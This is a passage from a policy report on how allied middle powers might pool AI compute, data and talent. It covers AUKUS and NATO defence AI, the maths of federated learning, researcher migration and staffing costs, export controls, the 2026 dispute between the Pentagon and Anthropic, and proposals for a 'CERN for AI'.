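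The three allies shared something close to the raw data that Lin-Greenberg expected them to withhold. But this was an easy case, because they had exchanged intelligence for decades and flew the same aircraft. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes told a UK Parliament inquiry into defence AI that the P-8 work relied on common data standards and a common cloud design.

Getting the algorithms into service has been slower. The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) describes their first flight on an Australian P-8, during an exercise in the summer of 2025. In June 2026, two and a half years after the first use on American aircraft, a British minister said in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Boeing P-8* (2026) that the algorithms were "planned" for Britain's aircraft. Britain was meanwhile receiving data and lessons from its partners' flights. The Australian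 department says the algorithms let crews find submarines faster than people could alone, but it gives no detection rate or count of false alarms.

Other AUKUS work is at a similar stage. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* reports that in a March 2026 experiment on Salisbury Plain, the three armies exchanged sensor and mission data in near real time through a shared command hub. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026) mentions early versions of a toolbox for training, retraining and sharing models.

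The UK House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) called progress on Pillar 2 "inadequate" and recommended postponing its expansion to other countries until the three partners had more to show. ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) points out that a successful experiment does not by itself give soldiers anything to use, and proposes judging the partnership partly by how long it takes to get from an agreed need to first use. By that measure, the main delay in the P-8 project came after the allies had agreed to share data, and Lin-Greenberg's argument does not really explain that delay.

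His point about disorder at home has held up better. The UK Parliament report found that developers often could not access data collected by Britain's defence ministry, even when it was unclassified. The ministry could improve access without negotiating with any ally.

NATO, with 32 members, took a different approach. In 2025 it bought a common system, a version of Maven from the American company Palantir, to connect its command systems and apply AI models to their data. A year earlier, CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* had warned that sharing data between members' systems would be difficult and that the alliance could not enforce common AI standards. By buying one system for its own headquarters, NATO avoided waiting for every member to adopt the same standards.

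According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the system met all of the military command's requirements in June 2026 and is cleared to run on NATO's classified network. It can use models from different companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. During an exercise with staff from all 32 members, it helped write scenarios and simulate the enemy's responses. NATO has therefore shown that the system works and that its staff can use it, but the announcement gives no evidence that they made better or faster decisions.

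Maven also requires less of members than joint training would. A model can use a document to answer a question without having been trained on it, so the owner can in principle withdraw the document later. A speaker quoted by AFCEA, a military communications association, describes cryptographic labels that stay attached to each piece of data as it moves between NATO's systems, so that the owner keeps control of it. Members pool some of their information this way, but they depend on an American supplier for the software.

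Even close partners may not all see the same data. The Lowy Institute's *AUKUS sees the sea not everyone will* asks which countries will receive the raw data from AUKUS sensors and which will get only a finished assessment. Countries that get only the assessment could act on a warning, but they could not use it to train their own submarine detector.

### Training without moving the data

Federated learning lets several data owners train one model without moving their records. It works much like the low-communication training that lets distant data centres share a training run, except that each site can use only its own data. The standard method, federated averaging, has five steps.

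1. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every site.
2. Each site trains the model on its own records for a while.
3. It sends back the new weights and keeps the records.
4. The coordinator averages the weights, giving more influence to sites with more data: w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k. Here w_k is the set of weights from site k, n_k is the number of records there, and n is the total number of records.
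5. The coordinator sends out the average, and the sites begin another round.

Suppose French hospitals have 600,000 scans and British hospitals have 400,000. If training moves one weight to 1.5 in France and 2.0 in Britain, the new value is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.0, or 1.7.

The scans stay on their own side of the Channel, but the model updates sent across it contain some information about them. Researchers have shown that an attacker who sees a site's update can sometimes reconstruct the records used to produce it, especially when the site trained on only a few. The finished model may also reveal records that it has memorised. European data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so sending its weights abroad can still fall under the GDPR.

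Sites can hide their updates from the coordinator by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. In a large group, this also protects the members from one another, but it doesn't work between two partners. If Britain knows the average and its own weights, it can work out the French weights by subtraction. Sites can also limit the influence of any one record and add random noise that does not cancel out, which better protects the people whose records are used but usually makes the model less accurate.

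Federated learning works best when the sites have similar data. Suppose the model has a single weight, w, and that its error is 4(w − 2)² on the French data and (w − 6)² on an equal amount of British data. Each country trains until its own error is as low as possible, so France reaches 2 and Britain reaches 6. The average is 4, where the two errors add up to 20. If the countries had put their data together, they would have reached 2.8, with a total error of 12.8. The simple average ignores that the French error grows four times as fast as the British error when the weight moves away from each country's best value. The sites can get closer to 2.8 by averaging after every small step, but then they have to communicate far more often.

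Real datasets can cause the same problem if hospitals use different scanners or treat different diseases. Zhao and colleagues tested an extreme case in 2018, where each participant had images of only one kind of object, and accuracy fell by up to about 55 per cent. Giving every participant a small common dataset recovered much of the lost accuracy. Allies could do the same with records they are free to share.

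The partnership between GENCI and the University of Bristol is a weaker precedent for pooling than Abecassis and colleagues suggest, because it is an agreement to study federated learning. According to the University of Bristol's *UK-France Summit*, the two will assess the method along with other techniques, exchange researchers and students, and hold joint seminars. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* still lists federated learning among the services Britain's portal for public AI computers is expected to offer in future.

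The partnership would be a good place to try federated learning. The GDPR would generally let French hospitals send data to Britain, so the method would mainly help with hospitals or ministries that refuse to let copies leave their control. But with only two partners, each could work out the other's updates.

### How much a frontier model gains

Allies' data would improve a frontier model only slightly. Researchers at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that the part of a language model's error caused by limited data is proportional to D^−0.28, where D is the amount of training text. The two allies with nearly identical web collections would each gain 5 per cent more text by pooling, which would reduce that part of the error by about 1.4 per cent. Doubling the text would reduce it by only about 18 per cent.

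This formula wrongly treats all text as equally useful. A national library's unpublished Polish books could noticeably improve a model's Polish while hardly changing its average score. But leading developers also improve their models by reinforcement learning, for which a coalition mainly needs compute and good problems.

Pooling is much more valuable for a specialised model whose training data nobody can download. If the same formula held for sonar, which is only a guess, 16 times as much data would more than halve the part of Britain's error that comes from limited data. Hospitals that each have a few cases of a rare disease could gain similarly. A coalition that wants a frontier model can therefore start training on public text while it negotiates over private records, which it can use later to adapt the finished model to particular jobs.

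## Bringing researchers and their know-how together

A coalition with enough chips and data still needs people who can turn them into a frontier model. Abecassis and colleagues think the middle powers have a good chance of finding them. They write that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. An inspiring joint project could therefore "call home" many of the field's leaders.

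### What the 87 counts

The figure comes from Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work where researchers label their own profiles by field. It covers the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on 25 October 2025. Of these, 87 either work at an institution outside the United States and China or originally came from outside those two countries.

Three hypothetical researchers show how broad this test is. An American professor in Toronto counts because of where she works. A German professor in Munich counts on both grounds, but he is already at home. A French engineer who has lived in California for 25 years counts because of where she was born. A coalition could call only the French engineer home, and she may have children in school and shares in her employer that keep her in California. The memo does not report how many of the 87 are like her. It also counts people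 from every other country, including countries that would never join the coalition.

Citations are a poor guide to who can build a frontier model today, because they favour long careers and open publication. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which tracked 42,000 AI researchers in American employment records, found that those who move to industry publish less and patent more. As the memo itself notes, leading AI companies often keep their methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them. An engineer who has spent three years training models at OpenAI may hardly appear in a citation ranking.

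Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* is broader and more recent. It sampled more than 10,000 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most selective, and defined their origin by where they took their first degree. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the two leaders.

| | Took first degree there | Worked there in 2025 | Worked there in 2022 |
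|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 34% | 46% |
| China | 57% | 41% | 27% |
| Everywhere else | 30% | 25% | 27% |

At most 55 per cent of these authors could pass the memo's test, and the share would be that high only if none had both studied and worked outside the two leading countries. Many had done both, so the true figure is lower. The two samples differ in age and eminence, but 87 per cent does not describe the field as a whole.

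Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. The share of US workers who switched to a job abroad rose from just under 3 per cent in 2021 to nearly 6 per cent in 2025, according to interface's *Talent in, talent out*.

The middle powers have not gained much from this so far. The United States still has the largest net inflow, and ThePrint, citing the same Stanford report, reports that India, Canada and Germany all lost more AI talent than they gained in 2025. Europe also keeps a smaller share of the people it educates. In Carnegie's sample, 60 per cent of European graduates worked in Europe, compared with 77 per cent for South Korea and 89 per cent for the United States.

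Even so, the coalition has many researchers. If Carnegie's sample is representative, about 6,400 of the conference's 25,677 authors already work outside the United States and China. Probably few of them have trained a frontier model, and some of those who have done so work for American companies, such as Google DeepMind in London.

### Know-how that does not add up

Much of what a frontier developer knows never appears in a paper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes this knowledge as spread across code, documents, conversations and experts' minds. Some of it is simple enough to leak in a chat at a party, while some takes tens of thousands of lines of code to implement.

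People learn the unwritten part mostly by doing the work. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that AI skills come from experience in firms that are already good at AI, and spread when staff change jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) draws on earlier studies of engineers and inventors to suggest that where a firm's recruits come from may matter as well as their number. In AI, those recruits would have to come from a few companies. A June 2025 Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?*, said that the handful of top researchers had built up "tribal knowledge" that is almost impossible to replicate.

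Suppose a frontier model requires expertise in ten areas, from cleaning data to keeping a huge training run stable. Canada's team covers the first six and France's covers the fourth to the eighth. Together they cover eight, and doubling both teams would still leave two gaps. One engineer who has worked in the missing areas elsewhere would be more useful than a hundred new colleagues with skills the teams already have.

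A team with outdated methods needs more computation to get the same results, and we can estimate roughly how much more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A team whose methods are m months out of date therefore needs about 2^(m/8) times as much computation, or 2.8 times as much if it is a year behind. With that lag, the 900,000 H100 equivalents that the six smaller G7 members may have would do the work of about 320,000. This is only a guide, because the average includes discoveries that everyone could read about, and some methods save more in large runs than in small ones.

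The gap may be much less than a year. Buck guesses in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, that inside access to a leading company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. By the same formula, a team that far behind would need only about a quarter more computation. But Buck was judging what is useful for AI safety. Buck also has many friends inside the companies, so a new team in Ottawa or Paris would probably know less.

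Outsiders have sometimes caught up quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. However, Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. The leading companies also copy good ideas, and researchers join them as well as leave. Know-how is also less useful without the hardware to apply it, so an engineer who knows how to keep 100,000 chips running is of limited use to a laboratory with 5,000.

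### What a frontier team would cost

Leicht has published the most detailed staffing estimate for a middle-power project. He wants most of the technical staff to be former employees of the leading companies, because they would bring those companies' practices with them. He calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage". The table gives his figures for four years, and the last column is calculated from them.

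| | People | Cost | Implied cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | about 7 | $2.5 billion | $357 million in total |
| Senior researchers | about 150 | $10 billion | $17 million a year |
| Technical staff | about 3,000 | $40 billion | $3.3 million a year |
| Compensation for shares that recruits give up | all of them | at least $10 billion | $3.2 million, once |

These lines add up to $62.5 billion, which Leicht gives as about $65 billion, roughly an eighth of his budget for the whole project. He says he is speculating and is confident only about the order of magnitude. The headcounts and pay are guesses, and his main outside reference point is reports of Meta's offers to top researchers.

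His budget line for senior researchers is more than twice what his own assumptions imply. He expects them to earn $5 million to $8 million a year, which comes to $3 billion to $4.8 billion for 150 people over four years.

The $40 billion for technical staff matters more. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, about a tenth of Leicht's average. His figure is higher partly because the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. If $1 million a year were enough, the staff cost would fall to $12 billion and the total to about $35 billion.

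The number of suitable people may limit the project more than money does. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from the firm Zeki, which found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten leading companies. Leicht's team would equal 15 per cent of them. The data may miss some people, and the project could train others, but training takes time.

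### Whether a public mission would draw people home

Abecassis and colleagues expect researchers to come for important work under democratic control as well as for pay, partly because many dislike the secrecy and concentrated power of the big companies.

There is some evidence for this. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers care about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to choose their own approach. DeepMind seems to have lost some of its appeal when it turned towards commercial products and restricted publication. According to Nolan, David Silver, who led some of DeepMind's best-known research, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Outside AI, Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) reports that foreign universities are attracting American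 scientists with stable funding and academic freedom.

*US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a study by Stanford and the Hoover Institution which found that China is regaining researchers who spent years in American institutions. But China has had much less success recruiting foreigners, despite a new visa and generous grants, according to *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026). This is a problem for a multinational project, which would need people to move abroad, such as a Korean researcher joining a laboratory in Paris. Having several sites would help, but it would also split up the team.

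Most people who leave DeepMind still choose its American rivals. In the past year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Those companies can offer shares and vast computing power, and Anthropic also says it has a mission. A project with a mission but few chips would struggle to compete. Money and famous founders are not enough either. Thinking Machines, a well-funded American start-up, lost four of its co-founders within a year.

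The coalition would also have to pay researchers more than ordinary public salaries. The top 1 per cent of publishing scientists in American industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. A parliament might approve billions for chips more readily than $5 million salaries for named people.

Leicht would begin by recruiting respected leaders from the middle powers and letting them recruit the rest. That makes sense, but those leaders will want to see a firm commitment of chips and money, and governments may want to see the leaders first. Each side could end up waiting for the other, the same problem that can stop allies from committing to any project that needs a minimum contribution.

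### Who may see what

A researcher who changes employers can take general skill and experience, but not confidential code or documents. The line between them is often unclear. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, list model architectures, training data and optimisation methods among the secrets that AI companies may try to protect in court. Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly using job interviews to extract confidential information. California voids most agreements that forbid staff to join a competitor, so the leading companies' employees there can usually move to a rival, but they must still keep their former employer's secrets.

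A government-backed project would face an extra danger under the American Economic Espionage Act, which makes stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The project could lawfully hire a former OpenAI engineer, but it would need strict rules about what the engineer may bring or disclose. Those rules would reduce the know-how that Leicht hopes to gain by hiring.

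Export law can restrict people who never leave the United States, even when their work has nothing to do with arms. Buchalter's *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (2026) explains that under the "deemed export" rule, letting a foreign employee see controlled technology can require a licence. If an American company shows such technology to an Indian engineer in Seattle, the law treats this as an export to India. Permanent residents are normally exempt. A similar rule covers re-exports, so a French laboratory using controlled American technology might need permission to show it to its own Indian staff.

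Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that when the US government brings an AI model under these rules, they can cover even use of the model through a company's internal software. The June 2026 order, for example, shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Rules based on nationality could exclude many of the researchers an American-led coalition needs. Carnegie's figures imply that about two-thirds of the conference's authors in the United States took their first degree elsewhere, though many will since have become citizens or permanent residents. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports that the abandoned January 2025 rule on model weights exempted regular employees of companies based in close allied countries, so the employer's location mattered more than the employee's nationality. Allies could adopt the same principle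 for a joint laboratory.

The middle powers can fix visa problems more easily than security clearance problems, because they can admit whom they like. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strongest protection to require government-standard vetting, limits on travel and communication, and strict compartments, in which each person learns only what the job requires. A team divided this way can't easily combine what its members know. It also loses much of the openness that might have attracted them.

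### AI agents as a second workforce

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can do some of the research work. Leicht says they already write and run the code at leading companies, while people mainly supply ideas and attend meetings. He expects agents to make up most of a frontier developer's workforce in 2027. Agents are easier to add than people because they don't need visas and any number of copies can work at once if there are enough chips. But every copy has the same weaknesses, so they may all miss the same mistake.

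AI models cannot yet fully replace staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees. A coalition would still need experienced people to choose the experiments and check the results.

The best AI agents belong to the companies the project would be trying to catch. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that as models learn to do researchers' work, a company has a strong incentive to use them itself instead of selling them to competitors. Leicht says Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models. He budgets $3 billion for foreign AI agents over the first 18 months, or roughly $670,000 a year for each of the 3,000 technical staff, and hopes another company would agree to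 sell.

Even with a willing seller, the coalition would have to send its code to a rival for improvement if the agents ran on the seller's machines. Leicht suggests running some of the agents on the project's own chips, which would help if the seller could not read the requests. Otherwise, the coalition's researchers could start with open-weight models and accept weaker tools than their competitors have until their own were better.

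Some researchers told Axios that they expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work. If they are right, a coalition that waits a few years may be able to hire them for less, but its progress will then depend more on chips and access to the best AI agents.

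## What governments can direct when companies own the capability

Companies own most of those chips, and the best AI agents too. A soldier can go to prison for refusing a general's order, but a company asked to let its government use a data centre can refuse, go to court, or comply slowly while its lawyers negotiate.

Money is part of the difference. Segal puts American federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, whereas private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The companies also understand their systems better than the officials who regulate them. In China, companies' interests sometimes differ from the state's, but the Communist Party is clearly in command. Segal counts the stability of that relationship among China's advantages. A coalition led by the United States may therefore face a rival that can more easily direct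 its companies.

### What a home government can order

A company's home government has the most ways to influence it, but few of them let officials decide what the company builds.

| Lever | What it can compel | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Particular terms, from companies that want the contract | Whether to sell to the government at all |
| Priority orders | Accepting the government's order and filling it first | Probably what kind of product to make |
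| Export control | An end to sales or access abroad | Whether to serve the foreigners it may still serve |
| Equity stake | Whatever the government's votes can carry | Nearly everything, if the stake is small |

The US government's strongest power over production comes from Title I of the 1950 Defense Production Act. Mayer Brown (2023) explains that the president can require companies to accept and prioritise defence contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. To control how a material reaches civilian buyers, the president must first find that it is essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise disrupt the civilian market badly enough to cause hardship.

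*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that whether the Act covers a demand on an AI company depends on what the government is asking for. The simplest use, called queue-jumping in the Lawfare version of the article, puts the government's order ahead of every other customer's. An order to train a new model without its usual safeguards would presumably be harder to defend in court.

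When some orders are given priority, allies' orders may be among those delayed. But the Act's definition of national defence includes military assistance to foreign nations, so Washington could in principle use it to move an ally's order forward.

Such orders can work fast. On 13 March 2026 the US Department of Energy used Title I to order Sable, an oil company, to carry oil through a pipeline system in California. The Roosevelt Institute (2026) reports that the pipeline was pumping within days, for the first time in over a decade. California sued the company for trespassing on state property. Sable seems to have welcomed the order, since it went to court to establish that the order freed it from state law. A company that objected could probably have delayed the restart for much longer.

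The Act also has less coercive provisions. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* mentions loans and other incentives for producing critical goods, and voluntary agreements between government and industry.

Export controls can only forbid, so although the US government used them to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, it could not have used them to make Anthropic serve a particular ally. The controls can, however, apply to goods made abroad. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that American rules cover some semiconductor equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.

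A government can also buy shares. With 10 per cent of the votes it can be outvoted, but with a majority it can replace the directors. Leicht proposes that governments own a joint developer from the start, on the model of the aircraft maker Airbus.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to use its position as a customer to change Anthropic's terms, and the result is the best recent evidence of how much influence that position gives a government. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms of use that applied to the Pentagon had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow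 "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The American government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei also thought today's models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon objected that no supplier should have a veto over it. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the company that its concerns were understandable but that other vendors had never raised them.

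On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would exclude it from defence work as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the two threats implied Claude was both dangerous and essential.

Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose to exclude it. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Hegseth also barred defence contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider. The Pentagon's formal letter of 4 March was narrower. Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) argued that the letter applied only to the use of Claude as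 a direct part of defence contracts.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, though the judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

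Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

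The Pentagon could therefore stop using Claude but could not make Anthropic supply it on the terms the Pentagon wanted. The contract gave the Pentagon little leverage. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, and Leicht reports that Anthropic pays its rival xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power, so the contract would have paid for about five days of that computing. The designation was a much bigger threat. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it still kept the two restrictions.

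Anthropic had little practical control over how the Pentagon used the model, however. The company can't directly see what customers do with Claude Gov, the version for national security, and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on them. The two restrictions in dispute were promises in a contract. By contrast, the Centers for Disease Control, a federal health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version in 2025, and that version refused some of its prompts. The agency had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem.

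An ally with an ordinary commercial account is in the same position as the health agency. It would have more freedom in practice if it could get a government version for its own systems.

### What a host government can do

An allied government has less influence over an American company's decisions, but it does control the land and the electricity grid that a data centre needs. Its options change as the project goes on:

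- Before construction, it can refuse planning permission or a grid connection, or grant them on conditions. It might require the owner to reserve a tenth of the chips for public use in an emergency.
- Once the site is running, it can tax and inspect it, fine the operator for breaking local law, and seek court orders against it.
- In a serious dispute, it can close the site or have the power cut off.
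- In an emergency, it may be able to take the site over. Many countries can requisition private property in return for compensation, but a law written with lorries and grain in mind may not clearly cover cloud services.

A government that seized a data center would get the chips but probably not a working service. The data center's administrators may be in Seattle, and they could erase a model's weights or withhold the encryption keys before officials reached the servers. The government could load an open-weight model instead, if it had engineers who knew how to run the site.

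The owner's home state may also retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to let a minister block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory in response, carmakers warned that they would have to halt production, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia makes simple chips, not AI chips, but a government that seized an American data centre would similarly risk losing access to American chips and models.

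Companies can put pressure on governments too. Segal thinks they could cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A host government therefore has the most bargaining power before the company builds, when it can still give the project to a competitor.

### One data centre and three governments

Suppose a data centre in Norway (state A) serves Norwegian hospitals. A company from the United States (state B) owns the centre, and the US government licensed the export of the centre's Nvidia chips. The hospitals use an open-weight model from Mistral, a developer in France (state C).

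| | Can it stop the service? | Can it requisition the site? | Can it move the work elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes, by closing the site | Yes, if its emergency law allows | Only if it has the weights, the data and other chips |
| United States | Yes, by ordering the owner to stop | Not physically; it could demand priority from the owner, but its reach abroad is uncertain | Only through the owner |
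| France | No, because the weights are public | No | No, though Mistral could offer the hospitals service from another site |
| The American owner | Yes, though it may have to pay damages | It already controls the site | Yes, within hours if it has spare chips elsewhere |

A decision in Oslo, in Washington or at the company's headquarters could cut off the hospitals' service, but only the company could easily move the work to another data centre. To move it themselves, the hospitals would need copies of the model's weights and their own data, and a contract with a second data centre.

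If Washington ordered the site's owner to stop and Norway ordered it to continue, the company would probably obey Washington, its home government. Norway would then have to seize the site to keep it running. The model would still work, but Norway would have to manage without Nvidia's support or replacement chips. France would have more power if the model were closed, because it could order the developer to end the service, much as Washington did in June 2026.

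A Norwegian owner would make an even bigger difference, because the United States could no longer order the data centre to shut down. Its main remaining power would be over the supply of chips.

Japan will be in roughly that position with Noetra, a company planning one of the country's largest AI projects. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that Noetra's cluster would have 27,500 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips and 140 megawatts of capacity. That is only about a fortieth of the power Leicht thinks a frontier project would need, but Noetra has the narrower purpose of developing models for robots and other machines. Japanese developers will get the weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* describes the programme behind Noetra as state-funded, but the government does not own the company. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*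 reports that SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda hold a majority.

The site, the main owners and the models will be Japanese, but the chips will come from an American supplier. Brookings concludes that this will keep the cluster exposed to US jurisdiction. The exposure is greatest before delivery, when Washington could stop the cluster from opening by refusing a licence. Once Noetra has the chips, they should keep working whatever Washington decides, but the US government could still block replacements and next-generation chips.

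Brookings expects that Washington might also respond to an independent middle-power project by tightening the terms on which allies may use American cloud services, or by using security ties as leverage. Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly buy and stockpile advanced chips and support other manufacturers, such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung.

A stockpile of chips would quickly lose its value for training leading models. If the computation used to train them keeps growing about fivefold a year, enough chips for a leading training run today would provide about a fifth of the computation needed for one next year. The stockpile would be more useful for keeping hospitals and ministries running through a cut-off. Rapidus and Samsung could reduce the dependence itself, though Brookings concedes that none of its proposals would close the gap in computing power.

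Nvidia may give allies some protection in the meantime. Leicht points out that the company wants many different buyers and has far more influence with the current administration than Anthropic does. It might persuade Washington to let sales to allies continue. But Leicht warns that this influence may not last, and that Nvidia may not have enough chips for all its best customers.

### Whether companies pool better than states

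There is good evidence from the middle powers that companies already combine AI capabilities across borders, and do it better than governments. Private ownership therefore does not necessarily prevent allies from combining their capabilities.

In April 2026 Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, announced a partnership, which did not need a treaty between their countries. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Schwarz Group, a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million in future financing and will lead Cohere's next funding round. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led a $2 billion investment in Mistral and agreed to use its AI in ASML's products and research. The EU was slower, opening the tender for its AI gigafactories almost a year and a half after it announced the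 programme in February 2025.

To the extent that Cohere and Aleph Alpha work as one company, their managers can put Canadian and German engineers on the same product without asking either government. But the sums are small compared with what the leading developers spend. Schwarz Group's $600 million would pay for about two weeks of the computing power that Anthropic rents from xAI.

A European-owned company can still depend on foreign suppliers. Brookings describes Mistral as increasingly reliant on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. The French government has authority over Mistral because the company is based in France, but it cannot order Nvidia to deliver chips or Microsoft to keep buying. Outside pressure threatens Mistral's ability to train new models more than it threatens the models Mistral has already published.

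Governments could buy control of such companies. Leicht estimates that buying about half of the middle powers' AI sector, including the parts of Mistral and Cohere/Aleph Alpha worth having, would cost around $25 billion. He proposes absorbing their teams into a new organisation because he thinks top researchers regard the existing companies as failures and would not join a continuation of them.

Anthropic's rental of xAI's Colossus cluster shows that a contract can move far more computing capacity than these partnerships have, even between competitors. The chips were already installed, so Anthropic did not have to build a data centre, and no legislature had to approve the money. An allied government could rent chips in the same way, and Leicht proposes starting a joint project partly on rented machines while it builds its own. But Anthropic and xAI are both American, so their contract was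 not exposed to policy changes in a second country.

It is also not an example of pooling, because Anthropic pays for the chips and decides what to run on them. When companies combine resources, one side often gives up the right to decide, temporarily in a rental or permanently in a takeover. This avoids the shared decisions that make joint projects between governments difficult. A government can rent out a supercomputer, but it can hardly sell its authority over national policy to another state.

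Noetra comes closer to real pooling because it has raised money from 44 companies and organisations for a common project. But a single government commissioned the work, and the models are mainly for developers in one country.

Private ownership is therefore a bigger obstacle to directing AI capabilities than to combining them. Companies combine when it suits their owners, whose interests may differ greatly from what an alliance needs. Schwarz Group had commercial reasons to back Cohere, but it might have none to give up half its computing capacity for three months because Japan was worried about China.

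A coalition could pay for that kind of commitment in advance. American airlines already pledge aircraft to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet in return for peacetime government business, and the Pentagon called on them in August 2021 to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan. Data centre owners could pledge chips on similar terms. At the price Anthropic pays, a fifth of xAI's cluster would cost $1 billion for four months, and the owner would probably also want a regular fee for maintaining the pledge.

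The United States has less need for such agreements with its own companies because it can already claim priority under the Defense Production Act. If a middle power signs with an American company, Washington could claim the same chips in a crisis or forbid the company to serve foreigners, even if the company wanted to honour its pledge. Middle powers would do better to sign with owners in their own countries and take delivery of the chips before they need them.

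## Designs for a joint AI project

Governments that cannot direct companies' AI could set up their own developer and run it jointly. People have been proposing this for almost a decade, usually as a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but they do not all have the same kind of institution in mind.

### What "CERN for AI" means

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". A reply under the post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* on the forum LessWrong summarises the catalogue, with some help from the AI model Claude. According to this summary, the label can mean a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to make European computing power competitive, or a joint project to build frontier models.

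These institutions would need different members. A testing institute would have good reason to include China, whereas a coalition building a frontier model against China would want to keep it out.

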